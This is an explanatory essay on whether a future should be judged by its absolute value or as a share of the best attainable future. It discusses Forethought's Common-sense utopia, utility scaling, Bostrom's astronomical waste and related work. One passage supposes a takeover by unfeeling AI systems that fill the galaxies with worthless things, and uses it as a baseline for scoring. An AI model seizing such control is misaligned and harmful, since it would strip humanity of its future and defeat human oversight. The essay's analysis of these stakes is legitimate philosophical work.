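# Judging a future by how good it is or by how close it comes to the best attainable

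## A good future that falls far short of the best

Common-sense utopia is an imagined future in which humanity has solved most of the problems that trouble it today. It comes from Forethought's August 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia*, by its researchers Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. People can agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether humanity would have done well to end up there.

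In Common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, about twelve times today's population. They live on Earth or elsewhere, as they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do nearly anything that does not harm someone else, do not suffer needlessly, and can join a wide range of groups and cultures. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world. Bargaining and collaboration have replaced war. People have stopped destroying the environment and repaired the damage, so Earth is a natural paradise. Animals suffer very little, as do any conscious computer programs or other non-biological beings.

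Few people would turn down Common-sense utopia. Yet in *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the step from today's world to Common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best attainable futures. He and Moorhouse still accept that many futures with only a small share of the attainable value "would be truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

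A wonderful future could fall far short of the best partly because it is small. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat Common-sense utopia as confined to our solar system, while the part of the universe that our descendants could affect contains some 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. If value adds up from place to place, and every star could support an equally good society, then Common-sense utopia achieves at most one part in 10²² of the possible value. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best, assuming that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use.

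A good future may also fall far short because of how it uses its resources. If conscious experience is all that matters, lives rich in friendship, art and achievement may waste matter and energy that could have supported far more bliss. If friendship and knowledge matter in their own right, a civilisation that devoted everything to bliss would miss nearly everything of value. The description of Common-sense utopia does not settle questions like these, or how large the population should be, and its inhabitants might get them wrong without ever feeling the loss. They have no particular reason to want a larger population, because it would do nothing for the people who already exist.

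Many people will find the tiny fraction absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call this position "easygoing liberalism". On this view, what matters is that people get to live the lives they want, and abundance and freedom are more or less enough for that. Common-sense utopia then has at least half the value of the best future humanity could achieve. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought article that uses the same example, also accepts that, by common sense, this future has at least a significant fraction of the best possible value. Estimates for the same society therefore range from one part in 10²² of the best possible value to half or more.

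The low figure is also easy to misread. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers, Moorhouse saw a "missing mood" in the habit of stating a future's value as a fraction of the best. A tiny fraction can make a world sound barren, but he wrote that the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be entirely real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

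### Four standards of comparison

How we judge Common-sense utopia depends on what we compare it with. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) observed that calculating the loss from a catastrophe requires considering how much value would come to exist without it. Judging a success also requires a baseline. Writers on the long-term future have used at least four: the world as it is now, nothing at all, what one had reason to expect, and the best that was attainable.

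Common-sense utopia is much better than the present world. But tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. If they are right, a future could be much better than the present without being especially good.

Common-sense utopia is also better than nothing at all, which in practice means human extinction with no worthwhile successor, at least for anyone who thinks that happy lives make the world better. Someone who gave suffering overwhelming weight could still object, because Common-sense utopia contains a little suffering.

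Defining what one had reason to expect is harder. The usual measure is expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of something worth 100, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining existential catastrophe by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, whereas Bostrom's definition was based on the most optimistic potential that humanity could reach. One of the paper's examples is a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. Most of the expected value is lost when the regime takes over, and a later escape would restore much of it.

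The same future can therefore rate differently by this standard, depending on when people form their expectations. Common-sense utopia would be an astonishing stroke of luck for people living under such a regime, but a disappointment for people who had good reason to expect something far better.

MacAskill offers some illustrative numbers that make the point sharper. Give humanity an 80% chance of surviving this century, and suppose that the future, if it does survive, is worth on average 10% of the best. The expected value is then 8% of the best. A future worth one part in 10²² falls almost the whole way below that, and a future worth more than half is far above it. (An easygoing liberal would presumably have expected more than 8% to begin with, so for them the pleasant surprise would be smaller.)

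The best attainable future is the most demanding of the four baselines. By this, Moorhouse and MacAskill mean a future about as good as the luckiest one in ten thousand, not a perfect one. The easygoing liberal thinks Common-sense utopia still does well by this standard, while others think it fails almost completely. Much of the disagreement is over scale.

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, so two flourishing galaxies are worth twice as much as one, and a single solar system is worth almost nothing by comparison. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit. If that limit is low enough, a hundred billion happy people may already be close to it, and more galaxies would add little.

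The difference is easy to write down. Total utilitarianism, the standard example of a linear view, measures the value of an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a bounded version of it:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the wellbeing levels of all the individuals, and f is a function that always rises as the total rises, but by less and less, and never passes a fixed limit. It matters a great deal where the limit is and what it applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, then everything humanity could ever do is a small addition to a very large total. Because f is nearly linear over so small a range, the bounded view then treats galaxies much as a linear view does.

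### How the question arose

The question came out of research on existential risk, which is, broadly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on it are longtermists, who hold that the effects of present decisions on the far future matter a great deal morally. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines strong longtermism as the further claim that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future.

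The idea of existential risk has involved a comparison with the best attainable future from the start. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential disasters into four kinds, of which only the "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on, but humanity never develops into the far more capable "posthuman" form that Bostrom hoped for. In a "shriek", humanity reaches that form but attains only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a slow decline in which the things people value either vanish or survive only to "a minuscule degree of what could have been achieved". Bostrom's scheme can therefore count a large, advanced and long-lived civilisation as a disaster because it falls far short of what it might have been. He admitted that nobody can say which scenarios are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable.

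The same paper contains a practical rule that works quite differently. The rule, which Bostrom called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He described it as a kind of satisficing rule, one that aims for good enough. It gives no reason to prefer one okay outcome to another, however much they differ in value.

That matters little if the futures above the line are all about equally good, and *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom saying something close to this. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful to the extent that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best track. If so, a future like Common-sense utopia would usually be a stage on the way to something better. Few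 futures would be very good but stuck far below the best, so it would hardly matter how one judged them.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, two of them written with Moorhouse, start from the opposite view, that most of the value at stake may lie between disaster and the best future. They mainly measure a future by the percentage of the best future's value that it achieves. MacAskill uses this measure to compare two ways of making the future go better, which he calls Surviving (avoiding a near-total loss of value this century) and Flourishing (improving the future that follows if we avoid that loss). *Beyond Existential Risk* followed in January 2026 and argued directly against Maxipok.

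### Two measures and four disputes

The comparative measure scores a future by its value as a share of the value of the best attainable future. The absolute measure scores a future by how good it is in itself, whatever else was attainable. The two are compatible as descriptions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill apply both in a single essay, but problems arise when we have to use one of them to decide a question.

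The simplest disagreement between the two measures is over how to describe such a future. Suppose humanity reaches Common-sense utopia and stays there permanently. Someone using the comparative measure on a linear view may say that the future went badly, because nearly all the value it could have had was lost. Someone using the absolute measure will reply that a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people isn't bad, and that at most it is less good than it might have been.

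The choice of standard matters more when there is a gamble to take. *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, a short summary of the Forethought essay, compares Common-sense utopia for certain with a gamble in which humanity has only a 10% chance of reaching one of the very best futures, and otherwise dies out within a few hundred years. Its authors report that their intuitions strongly favour the certain option, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

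The third dispute is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. If the term covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, then settling into Common-sense utopia for ever might qualify, even though the people living in it would be happy, free and at peace. Some will conclude that more is at stake than they had realised, and others that the definition is wrong.

The last dispute is about where to put money and effort. Someone who thinks humanity will probably do well enough if it survives has reason to concentrate on survival. But if even a very good future is likely to achieve only a hundredth of the value it could, there may be more to gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives, provided people today can find a way to do so.

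## How a future is scored as a fraction of the best

We need more than a ranking of futures to say that Common-sense utopia has a tenth of the value of the best attainable future, or one part in 10²². Many scales only put things in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8. These scores record only that topaz scratches talc and talc does not scratch topaz, so they don't mean that topaz is eight times as hard.

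Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to work out how far apart outcomes are in value. Knowing that A is better than B, and B better than C, does not settle whether B is nearly as good as A or hardly better than C. But if getting B for certain is better than a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B must be close to A in value. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more about what they value than their ranking of the outcomes does. John von Neumann rediscovered this and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

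### From a ranking of gambles to a scale

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. A guaranteed outcome is a prospect with only one possible outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views whose ranking of prospects from better to worse satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of prospects, either one is better or the two are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

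Continuity rules out infinite gaps in value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Someone would break this axiom if they thought Common-sense utopia was better than any gamble between the best future and extinction, however small the risk of extinction.

Independence is the most contentious of the four. It requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds. The rationale is that C is equally likely either way, so it should not affect the comparison. People who give extra weight to the worst possible outcome may disagree.

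Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of prospects meets all four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, such that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. They had one person's preferences in mind, but Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the theorem to an impartial ranking of how good prospects are, regardless of who prefers them. The philosopher John Broome had interpreted utilities similarly in 1991, as measures of what is objectively better or worse.

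The theorem does not pick out a single set of numbers. Multiply them all by the same positive number, add any constant, and the results rank every prospect as before:

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0

Temperature works the same way. The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale, since 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Comparisons between differences don't depend on the scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30 in Fahrenheit too. For this reason, Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, denies that the zero point is a "real" fact about anyone's utilities. "A tenth as good" therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses a zero.

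### Choosing the zero and the unit

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction with no morally valuable successor the value 0, and a best feasible future the value 1. To score any future F between these two, one looks for the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The expected value of that gamble is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

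and since F is equally good, F scores p. Starting from any other set of numbers u that fits the ranking, the same score comes out as

v(F) = [u(F) − u(extinction)] / [u(best feasible) − u(extinction)]

This is the share of the distance from extinction to the best feasible future that F covers.

A mostly-great future, which scores at least 50%, is therefore at least as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. A near-best future, which scores at least 90%, is at least as good as the same gamble with a 90% chance of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to crossing either threshold. By their definition, going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

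The top of the scale, a best feasible future, sits at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so its position depends on whose probabilities are used. If the standard depended on the odds at any given moment, a project that improved every possible future would also raise the standard, and the best would stay as far off as before, like "a receding oasis". To keep the standard fixed, Moorhouse and MacAskill use the probabilities of an observer who knows far more than anyone does today but still cannot predict chaotic processes. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement to the essay series, instead uses the 99.99th percentile of "your probability distribution", which is easier to apply but lets the standard move again.

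Each moral view also has its own best feasible future, since someone who cares only about bliss would rank the same futures differently from someone who cares about friendship and art.

### A worked example

These invented values illustrate how the scale behaves: extinction is worth 0, the present world prolonged 1, Common-sense utopia 1,000, the best feasible future 10 million, and a worst future minus 10 million. The present world prolonged is MacAskill's comparison case, in which the main features of today's world continue for as long as Common-sense utopia would last, and only human lives count.

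| Future | Invented value | Score with extinction as zero | Score if the best were worth 100 million | Score with the worst future as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Common-sense utopia | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 50.005% |
| Present world prolonged | 1 | 0.00001% | 0.000001% | 50.000005% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Worst future | −10,000,000 | −100% | −10% | 0% |

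A common-sense utopia has only 0.01% of the value of the best attainable future, but it is a thousand times as good as a continuation of the present world, based on the same figures.

If the best feasible future turned out to be ten times better than anyone had thought, common-sense utopia's score would drop to 0.001%, though nobody in it would be any worse off. Something similar has already happened. Forethought notes that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had supposed. On a linear view, that discovery cut the score of every future of a given size by the same factor.

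Moving the zero to the worst future makes the scale 20 million units long. Common-sense utopia then lies 10,001,000 units up, so it scores just over 50% and passes the threshold for a mostly-great future, but extinction also scores 50%.

The choice of zero doesn't change which prospects are better, because the ranking is fixed before a zero is chosen. For example, one prospect is Common-sense utopia for certain, and another is a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. With extinction as zero, the gamble is worth 0.1 and the utopia 0.0001. With the worst future as zero, extinction is worth 0.5, so the gamble is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, and the utopia about 0.5. The gamble ranks higher on both scales.

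The percentage gives a future's position between two chosen end points. It is also the chance of getting the better end point that would make a gamble between the two exactly as good as that future. It doesn't show how far apart the end points are, and so how much good 0.01 per cent represents. Scoring a future as a multiple of the present does show this, but it also requires choosing a zero point. If the worst future is set at zero, Common-sense utopia is only about 1.0001 times as good as the present world prolonged.

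Scoring extinction as 0 does not imply that it is neutral. Someone who thinks extinction would be a horror can use the scale without contradiction, just as someone can find 0 degrees Celsius unpleasantly cold.

### Whether a gamble can measure value

The gamble test scores a future by what gamble someone would consider equally good, so the score can reflect their caution about risk as well as how much value they think the future has. Suppose Common-sense utopia contains a quarter as much wellbeing as the best feasible future, and someone ranks it level with a coin toss between the best future and extinction. They may think extra wellbeing adds less and less value, so that a quarter of the wellbeing provides half the value. Or they may think wellbeing adds value at a steady rate, but be cautious about risking a good world. The gamble test gives Common-sense utopia 50% in either case.

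Buchak describes a long disagreement over whether preferences define utility or only help us discover it. If they define it, the two descriptions of the cautious person are equivalent and 50% is the answer, but if value exists beforehand, caution can distort the measurement. *Expected utility* (2002) cites theorists who saw little use for a notion of value separate from risk. Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept", and Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with the older idea. The paper also quotes Wakker's more tentative view that using such functions in welfare theory, or for any other choice without risk, is open to dispute.

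Moorhouse and MacAskill make the gamble the definition. This gives their percentages a precise meaning, at a price that is easy to overlook. "Common-sense utopia has less than 10% of the value of the best" now means the same as "a 10% chance of the best, with extinction otherwise, is better than Common-sense utopia". Nobody can then offer the low score as a reason for ranking the gamble higher. The reason has to come from somewhere else, such as an argument that value grows in proportion to resources. (Whether anyone ought to take a gamble that ranks higher is a further question, and Moorhouse and MacAskill leave room for thinking it wrong to do so.)

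### Scores near 0% and above 100%

On a linear view, percentage scores hide large differences between futures near the bottom of the scale. An ideal society that fills only the Milky Way scores one 20-billionth, which ranks it below a one-in-ten-billion chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. Yet an average galaxy has about 500 billion of the 10²² stars within reach. If each supported a society as good as Common-sense utopia, the galaxy would be worth 500 billion Common-sense utopias. Written as percentages, all these scores round to zero. The supplement counts any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as "near-0", which puts a flourishing galaxy in the same band as extinction. Writing the scores as powers of ten would preserve these differences.

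On a bounded view with a low enough ceiling, the same galaxy might score close to 100%. In a reply to Carl Shulman in the comments on *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, MacAskill rejected comparing scores across moral views as if they were fractions of the same quantity. He wrote that the scale from 0 to 100% seems natural only because of the notation. How to compare stakes between moral theories is a separate problem.

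The top of the scale is the 99.99th percentile, so one future in ten thousand is better still. A reader posting as OscarD raised this in the same discussion on 11 August 2025. He had assumed that the 99.99th percentile was roughly the best possible, but on an extreme enough view, most of the value might lie in the top 0.01% of futures, and the scale might then work less well. MacAskill replied the same morning, but only about a graph that OscarD had proposed in the same comment. He liked the graph and added that its probabilities should assume that people in the future are not trying to make things as good as possible.

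Futures better than the "best feasible" one can greatly affect expected value, even if they are very unlikely. Suppose one future in 100,000 is worth a million times as much as the best feasible future. That possibility alone adds 10 to the expected value of the future, or 1,000% on a scale that is meant to end at 100%. The supplement treats 100% as the ceiling on Flourishing when it calculates the room for improvement. If value has a tail like this, that ceiling is far too low, and "best feasible" is a misleading name for a future so much worse than the best ones. The problem disappears if value is bounded and the limit is close to the value of the best feasible future.

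### When there is no maximum, or no comparison

On an unbounded view, there is no limit in principle to how good a world could be. The scale still works if a civilisation has finite matter and energy, because it can do only so much good with them, and a percentile exists even where a maximum does not. Problems arise when the possibilities themselves are unlimited.

Buchak uses the St Petersburg lottery to illustrate this. It pays 1 dollar with probability ½, 2 dollars with probability ¼, 4 dollars with probability ⅛, and so on for ever. Each prize adds 50 cents to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite. If the value of the future followed the same pattern, the 99.99th percentile would be 8,192, but the average value would be infinite. Savage's own treatment of choices with infinitely many possible outcomes avoids such cases by requiring utility to be bounded.

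A single infinitely good outcome would do as much damage. If it were the best feasible future, any chance of it above zero, however small, would be better than any finite future. No such gamble would be an even trade for Common-sense utopia or a flourishing galaxy, so the continuity axiom would fail and neither future would strictly have a score, though loosely both would score zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the pursuit of infinite value in a footnote and leave it for later work.

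Other views fail to satisfy the first axiom, completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more or less good than a happy libertine's. The same doubt could arise in comparing a future of bliss with a future of art and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that completeness is "a very substantive assumption" and say that further work should examine how much their argument depends on it. They also cite Erik Carlson, who has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement on a scale with meaningful ratios. They accept that some moral views may not involve ranking outcomes by impartial goodness at all.

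Without completeness, a future may have a range of scores instead of a single one. Someone might be sure that Common-sense utopia is better than a 20% chance of the best and worse than a 70% chance, but have no view about the chances in between. Their score for it would run from 20% to 70%, and they could not say whether it was mostly great. The benchmark would also be hard to set, since finding the 99.99th percentile requires ranking all futures from worst to best.

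### Futures worse than extinction

A future full of suffering might be worse than extinction, and then the simple gamble test cannot score it. No mixture of extinction and the best feasible future is bad enough to match it. The axioms still supply a number, though the gamble has to go the other way round. One looks for the probability q at which a gamble between the terrible future, with chance q, and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction for certain. The terrible future then scores

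v = −(1 − q) / q

If a coin toss between the best and worst futures is as good as extinction, q is ½ and the worst future scores −1. Scores have an upper limit but no lower limit. In an illustrative table in Forethought's essay, the worst feasible future scores −1 on two moral views and −10,000 on a third. At −10,000, a gamble with a 1 in 10,001 chance of the worst future, and otherwise the best, is only as good as extinction.

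"A share of the value of the best" is a strange way to describe a score of −10,000. When scores can be negative, an average can also hide the risk of dystopia. A future certain to score 10% has the same expected value as a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of a dystopia that scores −1.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader whom Moorhouse addresses as James objected that the series assumes the future will be good on balance. James thought people might change so radically that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said he and MacAskill left them out because they wanted a more focused argument about making good futures better, not because they thought negative futures were very unlikely or worth ignoring.

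That is a fair reason for leaving them out of an essay, but the assumption still matters. The supplement assumes outright that the average future after survival scores above zero, because otherwise lowering humanity's chance of surviving would be better than raising it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats it as an open question whether, and how far, humanity's continued existence is morally desirable. He notes that our abysmal treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat other kinds of minds.

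### Which extinction counts as zero

Some ways of going extinct are better than others. OscarD pointed out that a violent and painful end ought to score below zero, while a pleasant decline lasting a million years ought to score above it. He guessed that zero was meant to describe something like everyone painlessly ceasing to exist tomorrow. MacAskill conceded the point, replying that the wording should at least have been "near-term extinction" and that an outcome worth exactly zero would need a very specific description.

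How much the choice of baseline matters depends on how valuable the best feasible future is. Suppose, on a bounded view, that the best feasible future is worth 10, Common-sense utopia 8, and a long, pleasant decline 4. Measured from a painless end tomorrow, worth 0, Common-sense utopia scores 80%. Measured from the pleasant decline, it scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the best feasible future were worth 10 million instead, the choice of baseline would change Common-sense utopia's score by a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

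The supplement defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and sets zero at the extinction of all Earth-originating life. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species would not count as zero, because whatever came after humanity could still matter. Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that some other species would eventually build a civilisation.

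The score also depends on what aliens would do without us. Forethought estimates about an even chance that they would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Any good they would have done with the resources we take must be subtracted from both our contribution and the best feasible one. If our future is worth 10 out of a possible 100, and aliens would have produced 2 in our place, we have added 8 out of a possible 98, so the score falls from 10% to about 8%.

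The hardest case for this definition is a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing and fill the galaxies with something worthless, such as paperclips. If they crowd out aliens who would have used those galaxies well, the outcome scores far below zero because Earth has made the universe much worse. For some comparisons, Forethought therefore sets zero at the value of this takeover. The extinction of all life on Earth without such a takeover would then score above zero, because it would leave the galaxies to the aliens.

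## The case for measuring against the best attainable future

Scoring a future as a share of the best is useful only if the best is a sensible benchmark. The simplest reason to think it is comes from how people make choices. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two vaccination programmes at the same price, one that would save 100 children and another that would save 10,000. If the ministry picks the smaller programme, it saves 100 children, but 9,900 more die than had to, and anyone reviewing the decision would count those deaths. Economists call the value of the best alternative someone gives up the opportunity cost of a choice.

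The same reasoning applies to whole futures. If humanity could steer towards either Common-sense utopia or something a thousand times better, the choice would depend on the gap between them. Even an accurate description of how happy everyone would be in Common-sense utopia doesn't show how large that gap is.

### Bostrom's calculation

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the first full statement of this argument, with numerical estimates. Stars are pouring energy into empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives. Some of that energy is lost for good each year that humanity delays settling space.

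Bostrom worked out the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to hold about 10¹³ stars. Using technology that researchers had at least outlined, he estimated, the resources around each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The number of human minds that the supercluster could run at once is therefore

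10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

A century of delay then means about 10³⁸ fewer human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second. For readers who doubt that computers could support minds, Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans alone. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically bring space settlement forward by only years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them. That is about as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of never settling space.

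This loss can occur without anyone suffering. On Bostrom's figures, if the people of a wonderfully happy planet wait another century before settling space, they forgo 10³⁸ lives, and if they never leave, they forgo nearly everything they could have attained. His paper is about the loss from delay, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion.

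Bostrom assumed that the extra lives would be worth living, that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. He thought many people who are not utilitarians should agree with him, including those who value noble character, close relationships or beauty. It is enough that some significant part of what they value keeps adding up as the population grows, which is not the case on a bounded view with a low ceiling.

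He also discussed an exception. Some people think we have obligations only to those who already exist or will exist whatever we do. For them, the main harm of sudden extinction might be that it takes around 40 years from each living person. Bostrom put a disaster of that size in the same range as world poverty and disease. (If some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, the stakes become enormous on this view too, but so does the case for speed.)

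Opportunity cost is a sound guide to choosing, but it gives less support than it may seem to for measuring a future against the best attainable one. The ministry could compare its two programmes by counting the children each would save, without scoring either as a percentage. An opportunity cost also requires that somebody had the opportunity, so if nobody could ever have steered humanity past Common-sense utopia, no opportunity was squandered.

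### Losses that contented people would not notice

History gives little reason to expect that people living in a future would notice if it had gone badly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. Often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong.

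Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that our society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it. The inductive argument is that most other societies have been, and we are in much the same position as they were. Williams writes that the Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they still kept slaves and crucified people. Abolishing human sacrifice was progress, but the Romans had no way of telling how much more remained to be made.

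Williams also argues that a society can be horribly wrong in many separate ways, so the chance of at least one such mistake is substantial even if each is unlikely. For example, if there are 20 possible mistakes, each independent and each with a 5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 64%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill extend Williams's idea from wrongdoing to lost value, whether or not anyone is to blame. One of their examples is the treatment of digital beings, computer-based minds whose interests might matter morally. If people own these beings as they now own software, the beings may be far worse off than they could have been, and they may greatly outnumber humans. If people instead give them full voting rights, they may soon outvote humanity, which would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important. Neither policy is safe on every reasonable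 moral view, yet humans might be content under either.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that future people might also engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Their satisfaction would then not be evidence that things had gone well.

The historical examples don't quite match the case that matters here, which is failing to notice the absence of some greater good. The Romans overlooked suffering that was in front of them. Slavery was dreadful for the people it enslaved, so it is as clearly bad by an absolute measure as by a comparative one. Still, people are probably no better at noticing an absent good, since nobody is there to complain about it.

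### Why "nearly ideal" is a poor guide

A farmer in 1700 might well have described a nearly ideal society as one where people have enough food, children who live to grow up, and some rest from heavy work. Hundreds of millions of people now have all three, and few of them think their society is nearly ideal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to get used to improvements in their lives. Someone thinks life would be almost perfect if only they had a certain thing, but when they get it, they find that life is better and still has a great deal of room for improvement. If people who reached Common-sense utopia would find the same, our sense that it is close to the best is mainly evidence that it is far better than the present.

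It's unclear which of the two judgements to trust, though. The farmer may have underestimated how good life could get, or people today may undervalue what they have. The treadmill is a reason to doubt our ratings of distant futures, but it doesn't prove that the later, less satisfied rating is right.

The best future could also be far better than anything we picture because the best experiences seem to be much better than most good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They doubt that he meant it literally, but they also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the experiences of human brains vary this much, other kinds of mind might have much more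 intense ones. This is speculative, and intensity is not the same as value, but a future limited to what people now enjoy could be missing most of what is possible.

### How one flaw can cost most of the value

A future that does well in nearly every respect may still fall far short of the best if its value is the product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a world of happy, free people who are all clones of one another. If value is happiness times freedom times diversity, the near-absence of diversity makes the world's value very low. They illustrate this with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would increase the product to 0.64.

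Their toy model has five factors:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages ½, so the average value of the future is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, so the first has only about 7% of the value of the second.

The benchmark for a best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile, where the model's value is about 0.64. By that standard, the top-quartile future achieves about 5% of the best, and only about one future in 160 is mostly great.

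These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If value is the average of the five factors instead of their product, the average future scores 0.5, which is at least half as good as any future could be. If the factors are still multiplied but each falls between 0.8 and 1, because a rich and free society rarely does very badly at anything important, the average product is 0.59 and the typical future is mostly great. An easygoing liberal could therefore accept the formula but dispute the range. The model is best read as an illustration of how a future that sounds wonderful could score 5%, not as evidence that it would.

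A different argument reaches a similar conclusion for some bounded views. Suppose a view totals good and bad separately before combining them, with upper limits of the same size on each. Suppose also that one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on goodness. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and one part in 10²² of it is bad, the bad part adds up to a solar system of misery. That is more than halfway to the limit on badness, so the future achieves less than half of the attainable value. Subtracting bad from good before applying the limit avoids this. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that adding one happy solar system to a million galaxies of exactly balanced good and bad could then turn a future worth no more than extinction into a mostly-great one.

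People seem to be bad at problems that involve multiplication. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent threats to human survival. Humanity had to survive all three, so the chances multiplied. Suppose the chance of surviving one threat is 4% and another 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while doubling the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. The experiments dealt with survival, not with the quality of a future, but Elga and colleagues suspect that people have the same trouble with other multiplicative problems. If so, people trying to improve a good future may neglect its one serious flaw.

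MacAskill's illustrative figure for a future in which humanity survives, 10% of the best, is close to but higher than what he actually expects. He bases his expectation not on the toy model but on two claims, that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best and that people are unlikely to home in on that range. The model is relevant only to the first claim, because it draws futures at random, as if nobody were trying to influence which one occurs.

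### What people say about a lost future

Psychologists can test whether people outside this debate count a lost future as part of the harm of a disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and everyone dying.

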